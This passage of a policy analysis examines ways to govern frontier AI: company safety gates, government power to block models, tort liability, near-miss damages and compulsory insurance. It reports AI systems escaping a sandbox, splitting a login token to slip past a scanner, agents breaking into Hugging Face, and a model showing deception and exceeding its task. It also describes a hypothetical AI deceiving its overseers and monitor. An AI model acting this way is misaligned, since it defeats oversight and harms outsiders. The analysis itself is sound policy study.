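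The aviation figure is also much easier to defend. Engineers can measure how often parts fail and check their predictions against a vast number of flights, whereas nobody has observed an AI takeover. A year without catastrophe would give a regulator very little evidence about which assessor was right. If the true risk were 1% a month for each of three companies, there would be a 70% chance of such a year. If the risk were a tenth of that, the chance would be 96%.

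Much would then depend on how the regulator combined the estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%. With equal weights, the average is 1.9% and the company has to act. If the third assessor's weight is 10% and the others' are 45% each, the average is 0.8% and the company can continue. The company's lawyers would ask why the regulator chose those weights.

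The assessors would also need to agree on what they were estimating. They might count a takeover as complete when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centres, or only when a billion people are dead. The AI Futures Project prefers early markers, because governments might be powerless by the time the late ones are reached, but admits that the early ones are vague. METR's report on four companies, probably the closest thing to such an assessment so far, gave no numerical estimates of risk.

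### OpenAI's own gates

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some development over safety for the first time, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 7 the company announced that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, at which its safety policy required a halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold after the two weeks.

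Other work restarted as staff moved each job into a more isolated computing environment. The largest run had to wait until smaller runs provided more evidence that the model behaved as intended. OpenAI didn't publish a score or other measurable condition for resuming, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it restarted too early.

OpenAI also introduced a faster check during training. Automated monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model behavior. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If the monitors detect the right things, a response within an hour would be a great improvement on the nearly two weeks it took in July.

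Alaga and Schuett's third step did not happen. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not join the pause, because it believed its guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might make a pause necessary.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Alaga and Schuett designed their scheme mainly around what models can do, but Astra failed because of how it behaved, so a capability test alone would probably not have stopped its release.

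This is good evidence that a safety test can lead a company to cancel a flagship release. OpenAI lost less than it might have, though, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and still had a new model to sell (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and a company can change its own rules. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. Both positions make sense for a company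 that fears losing to less careful competitors, but they also mean that companies are most likely to weaken voluntary rules when competition is fiercest.

### Dangers that appear before release

A rule that halts development only when a model fails a safety test depends on how reliable the test is, and OpenAI has described a case in which the tests missed a great deal. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, discusses a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff had told the model to post some results only to an internal chat. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them on a public website, as the benchmark's own instructions directed. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it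 later.

OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, which appeared only when staff began using the model. The company paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sessions instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

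OpenAI answers the objection about imperfect tests by saying that limited, monitored use should be part of the testing. This works when the early failures are small, but it is much less reassuring if a model's first serious failure is a disaster, and the July break-in happened during a test. A rule that applies only to release would not have stopped either incident. To cover them, a rule must also apply to training and internal use, as a risk ceiling would and as OpenAI's one-hour procedure does. Even an hour may be too long, since the model needed only that long to escape its sandbox.

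Companies could also train models to pass the tests without making them safer. Evaluators can keep some tests private and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 OpenAI released in 2023 was not the one outsiders had tested.

Pressure on testers would be harder to deal with. A critical audit report may embarrass a company, but a failed safety test could cost it billions of dollars, so it would have far more reason to argue with its assessors or try to replace them. The assessors' independence and access would matter even more than in an ordinary audit. Using several assessors helps because the company then has to persuade more than one. The AI Futures Project worries that a badly run risk ceiling could crowd out simpler rules that are harder to game.

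### The government's power to block a model

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a test without making release depend on the result. The head of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order explicitly authorises no mandatory licence, so a developer could presumably release a model despite a bad result.

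Ten days later the government blocked two models by other means. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of every user, so it shut off both models for all its customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the trigger was a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a stake in the matter, and the government hadn't published evidence that would let outsiders check the company's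 account.

The directive lacked nearly every part of a safety gate. It specified no test that Anthropic had failed and no condition for restoring access. Its legal basis was also questionable. Commerce normally uses such letters to control dealings with particular parties that may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, and Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Tech Policy Press reports that about two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found "appropriate safeguards" in place and let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Both models were available again on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

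The episode makes political misuse a serious objection. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two sides were still in court when the June directive arrived, according to the think tank R Street. This doesn't prove that the directive was retaliation, but nobody could rule that out, because the government had no public standard to cite.

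By August the administration had completed its voluntary framework. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers it a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, since companies now know what the Commerce Department can do to a model it objects to.

Amodei wants an open version of this power. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that accelerates the other three. He would add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Limiting the power to four risks should help, since an official who wanted to punish a company over a contract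 dispute would have to find an assessor willing to report one of those dangers. But a model could escape control or speed up research before its developer releases it, so a power over releases alone would come too late to prevent some of these dangers.

The AI Futures Project thinks compute limits are safer from political abuse than any rule based on judgements of risk. A limit applies to every company equally, and an official who overlooked a violation would be easier to catch. A rule tied to a safety test can respond to danger more precisely, but only because someone has discretion over what counts as dangerous. A statute could restrict that discretion, for example by letting a regulator block a model for 14 days on its own judgement, then requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and defend them in court. Anthropic might have lost access for nearly as long in June under such a rule,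 but it would have known what it had to fix.

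## Liability rules and how they change a developer's choices

A regulator that blocks a model has to judge in advance how dangerous it is, while liability leaves that judgement until later. A company can release the model without asking anyone, but it may have to pay for the harm that follows. That prospect should give the company a reason to prevent accidents and sometimes to delay the release.

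Liability rules come mostly from tort law, which lets people sue over injuries that someone else wrongfully caused. Tort law varies from state to state in the US. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes the danger from a frontier model as a cost that developers impose on everyone else. Economists often favor taxing such a cost, as with carbon emissions. Weil thinks a tax would be hard to set here, because nobody can say how much risk a particular decision at an AI lab adds. But once an AI system has injured someone, people can often trace the injury to the system and its developer.

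### Negligence, strict liability and the date of release

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The US judge Learned Hand gave the standard test in 1947. If a precaution costs *B* and would prevent a harm of size *L* that has probability *P*, leaving it out is negligent when

$$B < P \times L.$$

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

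Suppose a new model could cause an accident that costs outsiders $1 billion. The developer can release it immediately, either without safeguards or with standard safeguards that cost $20 million. It can also install the safeguards and delay release by three months to do new safety research, which costs another $15 million, mostly in lost sales. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Cost of precautions | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Developer's total cost, negligence | Developer's total cost, strict liability |
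|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once, no safeguards | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Release at once, standard safeguards | 20 | 4% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Safeguards, then three months of research | 35 | 1% | 10 | 35 | 45 |

The standard safeguards prevent $60 million of expected harm for $20 million, so a court would expect a developer to install them. A developer that does so owes nothing under a negligence rule if an accident happens anyway, and its cheapest choice is to release at once. Under strict liability, the developer would still pay for accidents that get past the safeguards. The research would lower its total cost from $60 million to $45 million, so it would wait three months for the research.

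Under Hand's formula, reasonable care should include the research too, since it costs $15 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm. A court that recognized this would call the early release negligent, and both rules would lead to the same choice. But the court would have to know that the research was possible and likely to work. Weil expects negligence law to require only well-established safety practices, and AI has few of those. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for better methods that courts don't yet know about.

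The liability rule can also affect whether the developer releases the model at all. Suppose the model would earn only $40 million before these costs. Even if negligence law required the research, the developer would make $5 million by releasing the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $5 million and would hold the model back until someone found a cheaper way to make it safe. Frontier models usually earn far more than $40 million, so strict liability would probably delay more releases than it cancelled.

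All this assumes that every victim sues and wins. If the developer instead expects to pay for only a share *q* of the harm, then under strict liability the research is worth doing only if 30*q* is more than 15, meaning that victims recover more than half of their losses. If they recover less than a third, even the standard safeguards cost the developer more than they save.

### What a claimant has to prove

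In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the product was defective. For a few activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting, the claimant only has to show that the activity caused the harm.

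Several cases against AI companies test these points.

| Case | What the claimants allege | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot contributed to a teenager's death | In 2025 a judge let product liability claims go ahead; the parties later settled |
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases, California | ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm | Pending |
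| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack | In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's agents broke California's computer crime law | Pending |
| State attorneys general | OpenAI misled the public about safety | Pending |
| Four non-profits against five AI companies | Developing frontier AI is itself unlawful | Pending |

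Most rulings so far have decided only whether a case may continue. In April, for example, a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a murder and suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

In the Florida State University case, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting says ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts are generally reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime that it could not have foreseen.

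Foreseeability is hard to apply to a general-purpose technology. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people use intelligence in everything they do, so it is hard to name a misuse that a developer could not foresee. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) raises the opposite concern, that complex systems may behave in ways nobody could have predicted. A developer could be liable for nearly everything or for very little, depending on which view a court takes.

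A claimant who alleges a defect may first have to show that the chatbot is a product. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that its chatbot was a service. The judge treated it as a product for claims about specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. US courts have split on whether social media platforms are products.

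Claimants often have to describe a safer design the company could have used. An engineer can point to the part of a car that failed, but no line of code in a language model produced the harmful answer. Amodei wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. Claimants can still criticise what surrounds the model, such as the lack of an alert when a user talks about suicide. This is probably why the current cases concentrate on design choices and missing safeguards.

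Companies may also argue that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, or that it is covered by Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from suits over other people's posts. In *Garcia*, the judge let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

### Causation, misuse and agents

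The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. A court would have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot, which is difficult even with a full record of the conversations.

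Causation could be even harder to prove when someone uses a model to attack other people. Suppose a terrorist group would have had a 10% chance of building a working weapon without AI, and a model raises that to 15%. If the attack succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is one in three. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that causation is more likely than not, so the victims would lose, even though the model accounted for a third of the risk. If the model had raised the group's chance to 25%, the probability that it made the difference would be 60%, and the developer might have to pay for all the harm. If the developer had kept logs of what the group asked the model, they would help a court decide.

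The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no such logs and can't withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of one of its open models. But he sees no way to hold Meta liable for less direct effects, for example if Chinese labs learned from its model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next model then hurt someone. He concludes that open models may need direct regulation.

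Harm by autonomous agents is already the subject of a lawsuit. On September 29 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. LASST alleges that roughly 700 agents took part (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026) and wants the court to prevent a repeat (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

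LASST relies on a California law that took effect in January. Under that law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself in a case over harm by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The company may still dispute causation and foreseeability. The computer crime law also requires LASST to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

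Some scholars would treat AI agents like employees, whose employer is liable for wrongs they commit at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) collects this and other arguments for strict liability, including that it is more predictable and leads to fewer lawsuits. The comparison works as long as somebody is in charge of the agent, but Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, warns that corporate liability doesn't cover agents with no owner. If an agent copied itself onto rented computers, a victim might have nobody to sue except whoever trained the model, possibly years earlier and in another country.

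The last element, damage, excludes some of the harms that worry people most. Weil acknowledges that nobody can easily claim compensation for a distorted election or political disinformation. The break-in itself did little damage, so a court that awarded only Hugging Face's losses would hardly affect OpenAI's plans.

### Suits over broken promises

State governments have avoided some of these difficulties. On October 14, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. The complaints cover harm to children, the collection of children's data, and rogue agents (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had already sued in June, and Texas followed with a consumer protection suit that also names Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI,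 Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

If the main charge is deception, a state can focus on what OpenAI promised and what it did, and may not have to prove what caused a particular person's harm. The attorneys general cite, among other things, OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its compute to safety research. That pledge had no legal force when OpenAI made it in 2023, so these suits could make companies' voluntary commitments more binding.

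They could also make companies promise less. A developer's own risk assessments are useful evidence for people who sue it, because they show what it could foresee. The complaint by the four non-profits quotes executives' warnings about catastrophe, and the attorneys general cite OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face break-in. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to investigate less or write less down. A legal duty to assess and report risks would help counter this, because failing to do so would also be an offence.

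### Weil's damages for near misses

Ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts. Weil proposes charging the developer for that risk when a smaller harm occurs.

He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The case also shows that the system was willing to deceive people, and it might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is

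$$0.002 \times \$1\ \text{trillion} = \$2\ \text{billion},$$

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The sum is right only if every risky deployment ends in a near miss that someone sues over. If only one in ten did, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk valued at $2 billion, so the award would have to be ten times as large. Weil accepts that the method fails if such near misses are unlikely.

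Weil also recognises that US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that they dislike awards many times the victim's losses. The award in his example is 200 times the losses. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. State courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, as Weil proposes, but they couldn't overrule the Supreme Court on the multiple.

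A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate and have to make it before anyone has seen the system fail. That's fair, but it doesn't make a jury's estimate any more accurate, and two juries could easily disagree as widely as a regulator's assessors.

Companies might respond to liability by preventing only small accidents. For example, a developer could train its models never to lie in drug trials without reducing their underlying willingness to deceive. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that liability could give companies strong reasons to eliminate warning signs without doing much about catastrophic risk. He would therefore set the highest punitive damages for the kinds of accident that a company can best prevent by also reducing that risk.

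The Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of near miss he has in mind. Under his rule, the most important evidence in court would be about how much worse the break-in could have been. Outside experts are already arguing about that, but OpenAI has had no financial reason to find out.

### Strict liability for the most autonomous systems

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, uncommon activities that can hurt other people however careful one is. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), but only for AI that is highly general, highly capable and highly autonomous all at once. He proposes that the law treat creating or operating such a system as abnormally dangerous. Anyone who trained or ran one would be strictly liable for the harm it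 caused, and a victim could recover the full amount from any of them.

Aguirre would exempt AI that is "weak", meaning roughly below expert level at its intended tasks, or "passive", meaning that it can do little without direct human involvement. A company could therefore avoid the rule by building less autonomous products, which is part of the rule's appeal to anyone who wants to steer AI development away from independent agents. A system counts as passive only if it would stay that way even after modest modification. Most current chatbots would not qualify, because a fairly simple program can turn one into an agent.

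He also wants a statute to specify when a court may order a company to stop developing a dangerous system. Others have considered criminal penalties. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares an escaped agent to chemicals leaking into a river, for which UK law can punish a company without proof of intent or negligence. It also discusses the objection that researchers are already trying to make AI safe, so a harsher penalty may not produce better methods.

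### Product liability bills and the European rules

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the more conventional AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle whether AI systems are products or services by classifying them as products, and it would let individuals, states and the US attorney general sue over unsafe designs, missing warnings and broken guarantees. Companies couldn't avoid liability through their terms of use. Claimants would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused the harm, so the bill would help victims of a badly designed chatbot more than victims of a catastrophic attack.

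The bill has not become law, and because Durbin is retiring, someone else will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate. That is four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, so Republican supporters such as Hawley would matter.

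One of the European Union's two liability proposals survived, but the other, the AI Liability Directive, did not. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make negligence easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, and would sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

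The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI. If a defect causes death, injury, property damage or loss of private data, the manufacturer must pay compensation even if it took reasonable care. A court may presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. This should help European claimants with the opacity that troubles American claimants.

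The directive has large gaps, however. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that frontier AI developers might be able to use quite often.

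### Whether damages could replace a speed limit

Liability slows a developer only when waiting reduces the damages it expects to pay by more than the profit it loses. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $20 million in profit, and it would have to pay in full for any accident. If the worst accident would cost $1 billion, another day of safety work is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of that accident by at least two percentage points. At that rate, a 10% risk would be gone in five days, so the developer would never wait long. If the accident would cost $100 billion, an improvement of 0.02 percentage points a day is enough, and the developer might wait for months.

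Liability claims over moderate harm would mainly push companies to add safeguards. Liability would slow development much only if companies expected to pay for disasters, which are the damages they are least likely to be able to afford.

Liability also affects release more than research. Customers can misuse a model or be harmed by it, whereas a model that helps design its successor may harm nobody outside the company until something goes badly wrong. A developer that feared lawsuits could withhold its best model from the public and keep using it for capability research. A waiting period has roughly the opposite effect, restricting research more than release.

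Courts are also slow. Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and their case is still pending more than 15 months later. AI companies have released several generations of models in that time. Weil concedes that judges may take too long to settle the rules, and wants legislators to write them in advance. Clear rules would help with harms that people survive and can sue over, but not with an irreversible loss of human control, which a verdict couldn't undo even if a court could still deliver one.

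A court can act before harm occurs by issuing an injunction. On November 12, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and list recursive self-improvement among the practices they consider unlawful, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that the groups say AI's advance has forced them to divert resources from other work. They presumably say this because they need to show some injury of their own.

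If the plaintiffs won, the leading American companies would be under a moratorium that had no compute threshold, end date or supervising department. A single state judge may well hesitate to order that. A narrower order, such as one requiring OpenAI to contain its agents during tests, would be easier to write and enforce.

In his November essay, Amodei argued that regulation should add to existing tort liability and not weaken it. He thinks that AI companies should pay for harm in proportion to their fault when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them from liability. But he disagrees with people who think liability alone is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough by itself, because the incentives "do not line up".

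Amodei's position is better for victims than the immunity some companies might like, but it is still a negligence rule. Under it, the developer in the example above would install the standard safeguards and release at once, unless the court knew enough to demand the research. Any further precautions would have to come from his proposed speed limits and audits. Weil would start with strict liability and use other rules to fill the gaps. He argues that companies understand their models better than regulators do, and will find the cheapest ways to make them safer if they have to pay for the risk.

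### Whether users should pay instead

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, thinks tort law is a poor way to hold developers responsible for what their customers do. If a criminal commits fraud by telephone, the victims can't sue the phone company, and nobody sues a power company because a customer misused electricity. He argues that AI will support just as many activities, so making developers liable for every misuse would be like making them liable for the harms of civilisation as a whole.

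He also doubts that courts would set damages at the right level. Very few tort cases reach trial, and juries award widely different amounts for similar injuries. Only about half of the money goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, fear of unpredictable awards left some vaccine makers, doctors and day-care centres unable to afford or even find insurance.

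The comparison with telephones is weaker for a frontier model. A phone company doesn't give callers the skills to commit fraud, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help with fraud and watch for people who keep trying. Ball partly accepts this, noting that if AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, pursuing each user separately would overwhelm the police and leave the developer with little reason to prevent the next 10,000. Many of those users would also be hard to find or unable to pay.

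His objection doesn't cover accidents that involve no customer. In 2025 he wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people online, few would dispute that OpenAI should be liable. The July break-in was close to this scenario. For misuse by customers, he would give developers legal protection if they agreed to meet a higher standard of care and let a private body certify that they met it.

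## Insurance, damage caps and legal shields

The threat of damages influences a company only up to the amount it could pay. Compulsory insurance could raise that amount a little and put an inspector inside the company. Damage caps and legal shields reduce what a developer would owe, usually in exchange for concessions such as audits or guaranteed compensation.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could order, so it isn't fully deterred by them. Take a company worth $500 billion whose model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. If *P* is the chance of the accident, *L* the harm and *A* what the company owns, it expects to pay at most

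$$P \times \min(L, A).$$

A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $25 billion of expected harm but save the company only $2.5 billion. A company that considered only its own costs would refuse to spend $3 billion on it. Such a company would also have no financial reason to reduce the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, because it would be bankrupt either way.

Strict liability doesn't help, because a company's wealth limits what it can pay under any legal rule. Victims would probably get less than a tenth of their losses. Much of an AI company's market value comes from expected future profits, and a catastrophe would wipe out most of those. Weil's damages for near misses would partly avoid the problem, because the company could still pay them.

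The largest companies have enough money to pay for smaller disasters themselves. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so any of them could pay $20 billion. He estimates that this is also about the most that insurers will cover for one company. If a company with $500 billion added a $20 billion policy, it could pay 10.4% of a $5 trillion loss instead of 10%. The case for making such companies buy insurance therefore depends mostly on what insurers do before an accident.

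### What compulsory insurance would add

Insurance makes a company pay for the risk of a disaster years in advance, so executives have to budget for it now even if they expect to avoid a disaster or to have left before one happens. The insurer also has its own money at stake, which gives it a reason to inspect the company. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on the findings. An AI insurer could also refuse to cover a company that lacked particular safeguards, as cyber insurers already do.

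Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout thinks inspections could outweigh this effect for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He sees less to gain for ordinary product failures, since the fear of losing customers already makes companies careful. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but didn't fund the paper.

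The effect of an insurance requirement depends heavily on how lawmakers write it. If they made many companies carry about $100 million of general AI cover, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The biggest developers would use captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company, so no outsider would inspect the developers. Trout proposes requiring only the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and barring them from using captives.

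Finding an insurer to sell this cover is difficult. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that the market would probably fail for limits much above $500 million. He wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to cover the risk jointly.

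Even at a 10% premium rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. That would hardly slow anyone down. But if the law required cover that no insurer would sell, it would unintentionally impose a moratorium, because developers would have to stop work.

### Where insurance fails

Insurers normally base premiums on past claims, but there are none for AI catastrophes, so they would have to rely on crude indicators such as a company's size and the industries it serves. A premium based on size might discourage fast expansion, but it wouldn't reward a company for being more careful than its rivals.

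Trout finds some encouragement in cyber insurance, which is also young and hard to price. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on cyber policies that year came to only about a third of premiums. Insurers did much worse with dangers they hadn't thought of, such as the September 11 attacks and the long pandemic lockdowns, and the first AI catastrophe could easily be another.

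AI losses may also arrive all at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer can plan for about ten claims a year, totaling $1 billion. If all the firms use the same model and a single flaw affects them all, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and then owe $100 billion. The average annual loss is the same, but the insurer needs a hundred times as much money available.

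Some harms would exceed any insurer's capital. US property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, which also had to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes. Trout suggests the government could insure disasters too large for the market and charge developers according to their risk. He recognises that the premium for human extinction would really be a tax, since nobody would be left to compensate.

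Under a negligence rule, research that raised the normal standard of care would make developers easier to sue. An insurer that covered every developer would want them all to meet the existing standard, but might not want a higher one. Trout therefore prefers to combine insurance with strict liability.

### What insurers cover and exclude

In late 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents that had happened so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations. Three kinds of policy might pay:

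- technology errors and omissions, if an AI agent gives a customer bad information or writes faulty code
- general liability, if AI in a physical product injures someone or damages property
- cyber, in some cases, if an AI agent creates a security hole or makes a data breach worse

Few policies mentioned AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover and dislike it, because courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. As losses grew, more insurers were adding exclusions for AI, so a company could lose cover that its policy had provided only by implication.

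Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one event. Most of the damage from a large AI-assisted attack would therefore be uninsured.

### Nuclear liability under the Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when companies wouldn't build nuclear power plants without a limit on what an accident could cost them. The Price-Anderson Act gave them one, along with a guaranteed source of money for victims. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe how it works today:

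1. The reactor's owner takes on all liability for damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, it must also give up most of its legal defences.
2. The owner's private insurance pays the first $500 million. The average premium for this cover was about $1.5 million per site in 2025.
3. If that isn't enough, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds $15 billion, but they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting it all would take more than six years.
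4. A surcharge of up to 5% can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
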